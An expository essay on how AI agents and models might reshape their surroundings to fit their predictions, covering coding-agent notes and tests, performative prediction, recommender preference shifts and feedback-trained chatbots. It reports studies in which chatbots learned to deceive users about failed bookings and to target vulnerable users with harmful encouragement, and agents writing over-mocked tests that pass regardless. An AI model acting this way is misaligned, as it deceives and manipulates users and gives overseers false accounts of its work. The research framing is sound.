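An agent can benefit from altering its surroundings without being rewarded for altering them. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, rewarding them only for reaching it. An agent with 16 adjustable weights for each action did better when it could see the shortest route than an agent with 64 did without a visible route. In another version, the agents left trails that slowly faded. An agent with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as a larger agent without one.

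The trail did part of the job of memory, as the notebook does in Clark and Chalmers's argument. But it appeared wherever the agent went, like the desire path on the grid, and Martin and colleagues leave open whether agents can learn to make useful trails on purpose. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) gives agents more ways to change their surroundings. They can carry seeds and water around a simulated landscape, so the researchers can study how farming might develop.

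*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had agents play hide-and-seek, in which one agent prepares the scene and another then searches for the first. By the fourth round of five games, hiders were moving panels to make a shelter. Agents in a 2019 OpenAI study needed about 25 million episodes to reach that stage, but they started from scratch, whereas the newer agents began with a pretrained model that already had general knowledge of objects and tools. Comparing the numbers therefore doesn't show which kind learns faster.

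These shelters do exist, unlike the one in the SMiRL drawing, but the agents built them to win. If hiding in the open had won more games, they would have had no reason to build. The shelters disappear when the game ends, and only a "playbook" lasts, a set of notes that the agents write after each round and later agents read before they play. This playbook is a form of ecological inheritance, and it seems to help. In another test, two cars had to cross a one-lane bridge in opposite directions, and their crossing time fell from 71 seconds in the first round to 41 in the fourth. In a third, an agent operating a wheel loader scored 30, then 0, then 30, then 90.9. Each round had only one episode, so luck may explain part of both results.

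### Notes for the next session

Software is a good place to look for lasting changes because coding agents can edit almost everything in a project, and later agents have to work with the result. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls Anthropic's Claude Code a niche constructor because it reshapes the code it will later work on. This description is plausible, but it doesn't show how much the changes help. Other researchers have measured the effects of the notes and instructions that agents leave behind.

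Some agents can't leave notes for later sessions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) identifies five that keep nothing from one session to the next, while Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write instructions that future sessions will load. Agents that can write notes often write few or none. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), agents wrote at most one note in each of five runs, although their instructions mentioned memory 32 times. In another run, the store already held four relevant notes, but the agent never looked at them in 114 turns.

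*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) found much the same with a small Gemma 4 model, which wrote notes in 6 of 48 runs. The researchers also tested automatically showing the agent its latest finding. The agent solved 47 of 98 tasks with this reminder and 48 without it. Running the same task twice changed the outcome about one time in five, so a difference of one task is not meaningful.

Many projects contain an instruction file for agents, often called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from projects whose developers had written such a file. When agents wrote the file, success fell by an average of 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, both within the range of chance, while costs rose by 20% and 23%. The developers' own files did significantly better than the agents' files,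 but not significantly better than no file. The agents followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more, but this did not significantly improve their success over having no file.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. Most failures came from poor implementation, which no description of the project would have fixed. The evidence on speed and cost is less consistent. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the median time to finish a task fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds when a file was present, and agents produced about 20% less text on average.

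Agents can also write "skills", reusable instructions for a type of task. In *SkillsBench* (2026), one agent wrote skills and a fresh agent used them. The second agent's success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills, whereas curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. A system in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) did much better. Its own skills raised its score from 74.9% to 85.2%, compared with 81.2% for skills written by people. The system also evaluates and manages its skills, which may explain some of the difference. In the same study, Claude Code scored slightly lower with its own skills than with human-written ones.

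Repeated rewriting also risks passing an earlier agent's mistakes to later agents along with its lessons. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) mentions an experiment in which agents revised their skills over four rounds, and accuracy rose and then fell.

### Tests that supply their own evidence

Agents also write tests, which later versions of the code may have to pass. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) finds that several strong models often write tests while repairing software, and notes that a test with a wrong expectation can misdirect the repair. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports a smaller gap in quality than expected between tests by agents and by people. Agents were only somewhat more likely to write weak checks, such as one that confirms a value exists but not what it is.

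The use of mocks looks more like self-evidencing. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake payment service that approves every payment. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) finds that coding agents rely heavily on mocks, which may make their tests worse at checking how real components interact. If an agent misunderstands the payment service, a mock built on that misunderstanding will still give the answer the agent expects, and the test will pass. But mocks are also easy to generate automatically, so agents may use them for convenience rather than to confirm their expectations.

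### What would make an agent do more than housekeeping

A note telling the next agent that a project uses odd function names makes that agent's expectations more accurate. Renaming the functions instead changes the project to fit what agents already expect, but an agent may do this only because regular names make the work easier. To test whether an agent prefers familiar code for its own sake, a researcher could give it a messy file that works and that nobody will need to edit again. An agent rewarded for finished tasks would have no reason to change the file, whereas one rewarded for familiarity would tidy it. The studies of notes, files and tests don't make this comparison.

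An agent will reshape the world to fit its model, other than by accident, only if three conditions hold. It must be able to change its surroundings, it must benefit later because they have become more predictable, and its training or planning must attribute that benefit to the change.

An agent has most use for control over its surroundings when they are turbulent, but that is also when control is hardest to get. In *Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to bring a grid towards a target density when the grid was passive, but succeeded only partly or not at all when it kept changing by its own rules. SMiRL agents do little in a quiet world, but a turbulent one is more likely to undo whatever they change.

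An agent can benefit later from a change it makes only if the change lasts and the agent, or a successor whose results count, encounters it again. In many simulations the world resets after each episode, so nothing an agent builds can help it in the next one. Code persists, but the evidence on instruction files shows that a lasting change may bring little benefit.

The shelter in the drawing shows why credit matters. Suppose a robot averages 2 nats of surprisal per step in the open, 4 nats during the ten steps it takes to build a shelter, and 0.2 nats inside. Building adds 20 nats of surprisal, which the robot makes up for after 12 steps indoors. But reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, then after discounting, building adds 13.0 nats and later saves only 6.3, even if the shelter lasts forever, so the robot should stay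 outside. At 99%, building adds 19 nats and saves 163, so the robot should build.

Ordinary training gives coding agents and similar systems no such credit across tasks, because it treats each task as a separate episode. (Language models first learn by predicting existing text, which their predictions can't change.) Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRise*, designed a training method that does. Their agent works through three related tasks and rewrites a document of advice after each of the first two. The advice earns credit only from later results:

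credit for the advice after task 1 = 0.6 × result of task 2 + 0.36 × result of task 3

In simulated text environments, the agent solved 85.9% of household tasks, 84.4% of shopping tasks and 54.6% of science tasks on the first attempt, compared with 83.6%, 77.3% and 46.1% for the best comparison method. These gains could come from better problem-solving as well as better advice. Longer sequences of household tasks provide stronger evidence that the advice helped. The agent's success rate rose from 83.6% with two tasks in a row to 87.5% with six, and only the document passed from one task to the next. The comparison methods showed no sustained improvement.

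*SkillOS* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to curate skills. If agents trained this way worked on a codebase that persisted across tasks, they could learn to make the code itself more regular, provided that regular code led to more successes. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the agent could pass on only its advice.

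## Would a language model change the world to fit its predictions?

Coding agents are rewarded for finishing tasks, but the language models inside them first learned by predicting text. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued that this makes a language model an unusual kind of active-inference agent. In 2023, the effects of a model's output had no quick way to feed back into its training. Kulveit and colleagues expected that if developers closed this loop, models would start reducing prediction error by changing the world, even if nobody meant to make them more like agents.

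### Words as actions

Pre-training is the longest stage of a language model's training. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text, and its loss (log loss) is the surprisal of the token that comes next. Kulveit and colleagues compare this stage to perception. The model is like someone overhearing human conversations that switch every few minutes to other speakers, places and years.

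A model in use also produces text that affects the world. People post it on web pages, carry out the plans it contains, pass it to other software, or pick up an idea from it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat the output as the active states of a Markov blanket and the training text as the sensory states. In 2023 feedback from the output to the training text was slow, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and little of the training text reflected what earlier models had done.

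In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan objected that a chatbot has a feedback loop, since each token it produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Kulveit agreed, but compared this to a short-term memory that the model never stores. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions.

A tighter loop should also help a model to recognise itself. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and must work out which figure on the screens is them. Waving a hand is a very effective way to find out. Even the slow loop through the web has had some effect on how models identify themselves. Kulveit mentions that models from other companies often called themselves ChatGPT, as one would expect if they had learned about chatbots from web text.

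### Three ways to close the loop

Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three routes and expected developers to pursue them for commercial reasons, since a model that learns from its users adapts faster. They call a loop tighter if it takes less time, each model keeps more of its predecessor's weights, and more of the training data comes from the model's own interactions.

The loosest route is to train a model on text that earlier models wrote, perhaps because people posted it online and nobody filtered it out. This has happened, since model-written text is now common on the web. But a sentence from a chat can take months to reach a new model, and it is mixed with a vast amount of other text.

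Developers also fine-tune new versions of a model on conversations with old ones, which is a more direct route. OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless users opt out, and in 2025 Anthropic began training on the chats of consumers who allow it.

The tightest feedback loop is continuous learning, in which users' responses update the model as they arrive. The best-known chatbots still come out as separate versions, but some narrower products learn from their users faster. In September 2025, the makers of the code editor Cursor said they were releasing new versions of their edit-suggestion model several times a day, trained on which suggestions programmers had accepted. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) discusses "self-evolving" language models, in which each update can change the data that the next update learns from.

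Cursor's loop is fast, but as the company describes it, the loop rewards each suggestion only for its own acceptance. A suggestion that also made the programmer's later edits easier to predict would get no extra reward.

### What living agents learn by acting

Friston and several colleagues see a deeper difference between language models and living agents. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2023), in *Generating meaning*, argue that the models in living brains are tied to the body and the world because they must control actions that keep the organism alive, whereas generative AI learns its models passively. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, add that organisms select much of their own experience. Almost everything a person sees, for example, follows an eye movement. Organisms also learn what matters to them from signals inside the body, such as hunger. A language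 model in pre-training can't choose what it reads, and nothing in the text is good or bad for it.

Kulveit and colleagues think this difference may mostly disappear as the feedback loop tightens. This is plausible for interaction, which comes in degrees, and training methods such as SkillRise already let language models act and learn from the results. But more interaction doesn't give a model needs of its own. In the interview, Kulveit accepts that a model fresh from pre-training has no equivalent of the body's fixed expectations, such as a temperature near 37 °C. Fine-tuning might supply some by fixing the model's expectations about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubts that these are deeply fixed, because undoing the safety fine-tuning of a very large model costs less than $100.

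According to Kulveit, an active-inference system without fixed expectations would by default try to make its environment more predictable. Whether a language model would do the same depends on how its training treats predictions that affect what they predict.

### A market that opens if traders expect it to

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other performative predictions make themselves wrong, as when a traffic app recommends a road it expects to be clear and drivers fill it.

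Imagine a website that publishes the probability that a street market will open on Saturday. Traders read the forecast and stay at home if they doubt that others will come. If the site publishes 50%, the market opens on half of all Saturdays, and if it publishes 99%, the market opens on 99 Saturdays in 100. Either forecast makes itself true, but they differ in expected log loss:

at 50%: −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats

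at 99%: −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056 nats

The site retrains by recording how often the market opened under the last forecast and publishing that figure as the next forecast. Where the forecast settles depends on where it starts. If a forecast of 60% leads to an opening rate of 54%, and 54% leads to 52%, the forecast will settle at 50%. If 90% leads to 96%, and 96% to 98%, it will settle at 99%.

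Retraining can't move the site from 50% to 99%, because it scores every possible forecast on Saturdays when the site published 50%. On those Saturdays, a 99% forecast would have had an expected loss of 2.31 nats. An objective that accounted for the forecast's influence would score 99% on Saturdays when the site published 99%. The expected loss would then be 0.056 nats, so 99% would score better than 50%.

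Perdomo and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of solution formally. Let D(θ) be the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. Then

θ is stable if no other parameters have a lower expected loss on D(θ)

θ is optimal if no other parameters θ′ have a lower expected loss on their own data, D(θ′)

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal.

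Optimal forecasts can also be inaccurate. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the forecast affects a biased coin. Suppose the probability of heads is, say, 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. Retraining settles on a forecast of 0.75, which is exactly right. But a forecast of 0.83 has the lowest expected squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin easier to predict, and this reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds. An objective that counts the forecast's influence on the outcome can therefore reward changing the world to make it more predictable, as the crooked scientist does.

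### When the influence is strong

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when the influence is strong, provided that something independent of the model also affects the outcome. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the ones with high predictions more prominently:

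average watch time = stable part + β × predicted watch time

If a video's quality contributes 2 minutes and the platform's influence, β, is 0.5, retraining settles at a prediction of 4 minutes, half of which comes from the prediction itself. A weaker video whose quality contributes 1 minute settles at 2 with the same β, so the better video stays ahead. But if β is 0.8 for the weaker video, its prediction settles at 5 minutes and it overtakes the better one. When β is above 1, retraining would drive predictions up without limit unless large predictions are penalized enough.

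Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained on a mixture of real and generated text. Other researchers had found that repeated training on generated text can make a model degenerate, and that enough real text can prevent this. The real text acts as the stable part, and it can also make the first model's influence fade over successive rounds. Retraining of this kind limits how far a model can drift because of its own habits, and it never involves searching for the text that would be easiest to predict.

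### What training on fixed text leaves out

The reason lies in what training calculates. Let L be the loss and p(Z; θ) the probability of data Z when a model with parameters θ is in use. If we count the model's influence, the slope of its expected loss is

slope = E[dL/dθ] + E[L × d ln p(Z; θ)/dθ]

The first term measures how a change in the model would improve its fit to the data it has. The second measures how the change would alter the data. Training on fixed text uses only the first term, because adjusting the weights can't change the text. This is true even if an earlier model wrote half of it. The new model learns the earlier model's habits because they appear in the text it is trained to predict, and training gives no extra reward for habits that made the text more predictable.

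A closed loop alone can therefore satisfy two of the three conditions for an agent to reshape the world to fit its model. The language model can change its surroundings, and a later model may benefit, but training doesn't attribute the benefit to the change. This is the weak step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

A defender could answer that the loop still preserves influential outputs. If a model finds a clear way to explain a formula, students may repeat it and textbooks may print it, and the next round of training will strengthen whatever produced it. This is a form of selection, but it favours what people copy, whether or not that makes text more predictable, and a surprising joke can spread as well as a clear explanation.

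Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four other ways a model could still come to exploit its influence on outcomes. It might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. Competition or evolutionary training might select models that influence outcomes. A model trained only on historical data might start exploiting its influence once it was in use and had information that its predictions affected outcomes. Or developers might replace gradient-based training with some other method.

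### The same loss, a different learner

Selection between models has had this effect in experiments. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners would change their own future data when doing so made their task easier.

In the simplest task, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an average squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for that number reduces this to about 1.25.

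Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. Large populations often learned to make a bad prediction in one round to make the next round easier. The loss function had not changed, but the selection step compared learners after their earlier predictions had affected the task.

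A second task was a game in which cooperating loses a learner half a point now but earns it one point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to value only immediate reward, so they should never have cooperated. Ordinary training passed this test too, but population-based training often failed it, even when selection took place after every step. The likely reason is that a learner cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is collecting the reward for that and looks successful.

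Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, can make the same mistake without any selection between learners. When the researchers gave it an artificial first memory and chose its starting state, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Without that kind of start, it always learned not to cooperate.

The third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article made them more interested in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Some drift was therefore built in, and the experiment tested whether the training method would add to it. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.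 Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another. This largely worked in the two simple tasks, although with ten learners and selection at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work for the news service.

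Developers of language models also select among candidate versions, dropping those that do worse on tests and user ratings. They compare far fewer candidates than the populations of up to 1,000 in these experiments, so a strategy of this kind is less likely to arise by chance. The risk grows if a candidate's output can affect the data or users it will later be tested on.

### The Predict-O-Matic

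Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine that learns to predict whatever people ask about. An intern worries that several different predictions might each make themselves true, leaving the machine to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its answers to resemble what has happened, so its answers may keep cycling without ever reaching a self-fulfilling prediction. An economist compares the strategies inside the machine to traders in a prediction market, who can profit by causing an event that nobody else expected.

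John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would by default treat itself like any other object in its model of the world, and would have no reason to seek self-fulfilling predictions. In the discussion that followed, Demski described a person who often asks the machine what they will do and then does it. The first predictions make the person slightly more regular. The machine learns the more regular pattern, the person follows its new predictions, and their behaviour becomes more regular still. Together they arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction that neither was seeking, as the website did with its forecast for the market.

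Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, thought that training would favour a model that could find self-fulfilling predictions if its predictions affected the data used to judge it. He agreed that the model probably wouldn't behave this way if developers trained it only on data it couldn't affect and then froze it. Those conditions fairly describe pre-training on a fixed body of text, but not a model that keeps learning from its users.

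Hudson suggests a way to score predictors that would remove their incentive to steer decisions. Someone asks an adviser how likely each of two actions is to succeed, and plans to take the likelier one. The true chances are 50% for the first action and 25% for the second. An adviser with a log score does better by understating the first action's chances so that the second is chosen, because the second action's outcome is easier to predict, with an expected loss of 0.56 nats instead of 0.69. With two advisers, each can receive their own score minus the other's. An easier outcome then raises both original scores equally, so neither adviser gains from steering the choice. In a toy environment, training on this difference prevented manipulation and could remove it from models that had already learned it.

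Hudson's main proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. The economist's trader is a harder case, because the trader profits from being the only one who knows what is about to happen.

### The spread of "delve"

Human language is already becoming more like the output of language models. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) examined more than 15 million abstracts and found a sudden rise in style words such as "delves" after chatbots became popular. It estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

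That figure mostly reflects people using models to write. Speech is better evidence that people's own language is changing. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that after ChatGPT was released, words typical of it became more common in academic talks on YouTube. This isn't conclusive either, because some speakers may have read from scripts that a model had helped to write.

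People can also move away from a model. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve" became rarer in scientific abstracts soon after commentators pointed it out as a sign of ChatGPT, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept becoming more common. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a split can mislead a learner. In the worst case, the people in its sample fulfil its predictions while the wider population acts against them. A developer who studied only regular chatbot users might conclude that everyone was adopting the model's style.

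Language models can also make the world more like their predictions by favouring text like their own. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) report that language models choosing between products, academic papers and films tended to pick those described by a model over those described by a person. If AI agents choose what people buy or read, sellers and writers will have a reason to let models write for them. Pezzulo and colleagues expect something similar with robots, and suggest that people might simplify homes, roads and the way they communicate to suit what AI systems can handle.

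A simple calculation shows how language can drift without any steering. People left to themselves use a certain phrase in 1% of paragraphs. The previous model wrote 30% of each new body of training text, and fine-tuning makes every model use the phrase twice as often as its training text did. Then

next share = 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 2 × present share

The phrase settles at 1.75% of paragraphs in the training text and 3.5% in the model's own output. Later models assign the phrase a higher probability, and the text contains more of it, but training never compares this outcome with one in which the phrase is rare. If fine-tuning had halved the use of the phrase, its share would have settled at 0.82%. The text drifts toward whatever phrasing the models tend to produce, whether or not that phrasing makes text easier to predict.

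A model that was steering would produce outputs that made later text easier to predict, even when those outputs made its present answers worse. Krueger and colleagues could detect steering because their learners predicted 0.5 for a number that averaged zero. The studies of vocabulary and of models' preferences don't measure this trade-off.

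## What happens when people and other agents are among the surroundings?

A recommender system selects which posts, videos or products to show someone, usually by predicting what that person will click. Its surroundings include people's tastes, which can change in response to what it shows. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks would get more of them by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by showing users what they already like. Russell thought this was already happening. He suggested that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, and he listed a resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

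### What a predictable user is worth

Suppose a user is in the mood for football on half of all days and cooking on the other half, and the recommender can't predict the day's mood. The user clicks 90% of the time on a post that suits the mood and 10% of the time on one that doesn't, so either kind of post gets a click half the time. If the user came to want football on 95% of days, football posts would get clicks 86% of the time. Suppose the recommender can produce this change by showing one post a day for 20 days, and the user clicks on only 30% of those posts. The recommender gets 4 fewer clicks over those 20 days and makes up for them within the next 12.

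A recommender that learns only from the next click isn't rewarded for shifting users' preferences to get more clicks later, whereas one that gets credit for clicks over several months is. Reinforcement learning can give this longer-term credit, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that companies including YouTube and Meta have used it for recommendation.

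In Russell's argument, users' predictability is only a means to more clicks. A system rewarded only for accurate predictions would do equally well with a user who clicked on 10% of posts and one who clicked on 90%, because the average surprisal is 0.33 nats in both cases. It could therefore do well by showing people boring posts that they rarely click on.

zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, asked members of an online forum for evidence that Russell's mechanism was already at work. The replies included anecdotes about news channels but no experiment that tested the claim. One participant offered a simpler explanation, which is that people click on extreme posts, so the algorithm shows them more, and they become more extreme as a result. On this account, the algorithm gains nothing from the change in its users. The same participant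 suggested a way to tell the two apart: let the algorithm choose between a post that people are likely to click and one that they are less likely to click but that would polarise those who did. An algorithm that chose the polarising post would be giving up clicks now for clicks later, much as some learners in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues made a bad prediction to make the next round easier.

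### Tastes on a circle

Carroll and colleagues tested the long-term incentive on simulated users, whose tastes they represented as directions on a circle. The closer an item's direction is to the user's taste, the better it matches. Users choose among the items on offer by the rule

P(item) ∝ share of the offer × e^(β × match)

A higher β makes users' choices less random. Between two equally common items with matches of 1 and 0, a user picks the better match 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 4. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's taste, peaking at 1 for one taste and at 4 for another, so some tastes were easier to serve than others. All users started with similar tastes, away from both peaks. Their tastes then moved towards the tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy.

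A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove most users to one region of the circle and scored 7.49 for engagement. A short-sighted one pulled them the same way, but less strongly, and scored 5.71. Carroll and colleagues also scored the chosen items by users' initial tastes. On that measure, the short-sighted recommender scored 1.99 and the long-term one −0.08, so the long-term recommender's users ended up with items that would have been worthless to them at the start.

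Carroll and colleagues built predictable tastes into their simulation to bring out the incentive. The simulation therefore shows that a recommender can find and exploit such tastes when they exist, but not that real people have them.

They also tried a remedy that gave the recommender additional rewards for showing items that suited users' original tastes and the tastes users would have developed if they had seen random items. The score by original tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is less than the short-sighted recommender earned without the remedy. When the recommender trained on a learned model of users, as a company would probably have to do, the loss was 14%. The remedy also discourages changes that people would welcome, such as discovering opera, because these move people away from their original tastes just as discovering a conspiracy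 theory does.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead remove the reward for changing people, without adding a reward for keeping them the same. In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues' agent calculates what each action would earn if the person stayed on the path, so it takes the long one. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short path.

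For a recommender, the two ways of scoring an action are

ordinary score = expected clicks, given the tastes that the action produces

path-specific score = expected clicks, given the tastes users would have had anyway

Under the second rule, the 20-day campaign to make someone a football fan would lose 4 clicks and gain nothing in return. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. The method slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

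The greater drawback is that designers need a causal model of how recommendations change people, and beyond a single step they can't derive the necessary quantities from experiments without further assumptions. Someone must also decide which parts of a person's mind the system should have no incentive to influence. Even then, removing that incentive doesn't make an influential system harmless. In the simulation, users' interests still drifted, even under a recommender that chose at random, because they became more interested in whatever they saw.

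### Switching the feed on and off

Experiments on real platforms show that feeds can change people's attitudes, but haven't measured whether feeds make people easier to predict. The results depend on which way researchers change the feed. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This lowered engagement but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

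Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching X's ranked feed on and off. In 2023 they randomly assigned US users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected party identification or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

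Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. After switching to the ranked feed, 11.7% of users followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Users keep following these accounts after they switch the ranking off, so their chronological feed still contains some of what the algorithm introduced. The list of accounts persists like a worn path, so the null results from Meta don't rule out an earlier effect.

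The absence of polarisation counts against Russell's proposal, at least over seven weeks, that users become more extreme and therefore more predictable. A more direct test would be to expose one group to a recommender, then show that group and a control group the same posts and compare how well a fixed model predicts each group's clicks. zdgroff proposed an experiment much like this.

Other studies have tested whether ranking posts differently can reduce polarisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment that reordered hostile political posts for 1,256 users of X. Showing fewer of these posts narrowed the gap in users' feelings towards the two parties by about 2 degrees on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026)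 compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own in a six-month experiment with 9,386 participants across Facebook, Reddit and X.

Together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, including a drop of 1.5 degrees in the gap between the parties. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences.

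Effects this small are expensive to monitor. Researchers would need about 17,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations from a single survey. Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces that number, but people drop out. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. A platform could monitor its own effects far more cheaply if it kept some users on an unaltered feed and let outsiders check the results.

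### Two users in a hundred

Chatbots can learn from a more direct signal than clicks, such as a thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users talked about temptations such as drugs and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, which it learned to do after a few rounds of training. In another setting, where its booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their tickets had been booked, since they couldn't see the error.

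When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from how they described themselves, and it gave the others appropriate advice. A rough calculation shows why average ratings would hardly reveal this targeting. If the 2% approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 20% of the time, and everyone else does the reverse, giving everyone sound advice earns approval 88.6% of the time. Encouraging only the 2% raises that to just 90%.

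Williams and colleagues found it hard to remove the behaviour. Adding safety examples improved scores on standard tests but had little effect on the behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked somewhat better. But in the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking at all. This is harder to detect, so filtering can hide the problem that remains.

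Most of this exploits users as they already are. The setting that came closest to niche construction was one where simulated users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. It changed what users did and benefited from the change, but only within a two-turn conversation. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer schemes would emerge. None of the experiments involved real users.

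### An office that uses the same power every day

In those studies, systems earned clicks or approval, and predictable people were at most a means to that end. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, rewarded a system for predictability itself. Their controller sets hourly electricity prices for the workers in an office, who move their energy use to cheaper hours. It earns one reward for keeping the bill low and another, taken from SMiRL, for keeping demand familiar:

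steadiness reward = −Σ [ln σ + (s − μ)² / 2σ²]

For each hour of the day, s is the electricity workers use, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of past use at that hour. The sum runs over the hours. An office that uses a lot of power every day can score as well as one that uses little, because the score measures only how regular the use is, not whether the workers are comfortable or can get their work done.

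With a weight of 0.12 on the steadiness reward, the simulated office workers' demand varied less from day to day, and the controller learned the best prices in about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without the reward. A weight of 0.01 made no real difference. At 0.25 or more, the controller did worse than one with no steadiness reward, perhaps because it explored too little.

The controller achieved this regularity by pushing demand into the hours just before the peak price. That suits the building's manager, but Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the spike would be bad for the grid if many offices did the same. They propose changing the reward so that demand spreads over all the off-peak hours. Someone had to look at the surroundings as well as the controller's score to see that this change was needed.

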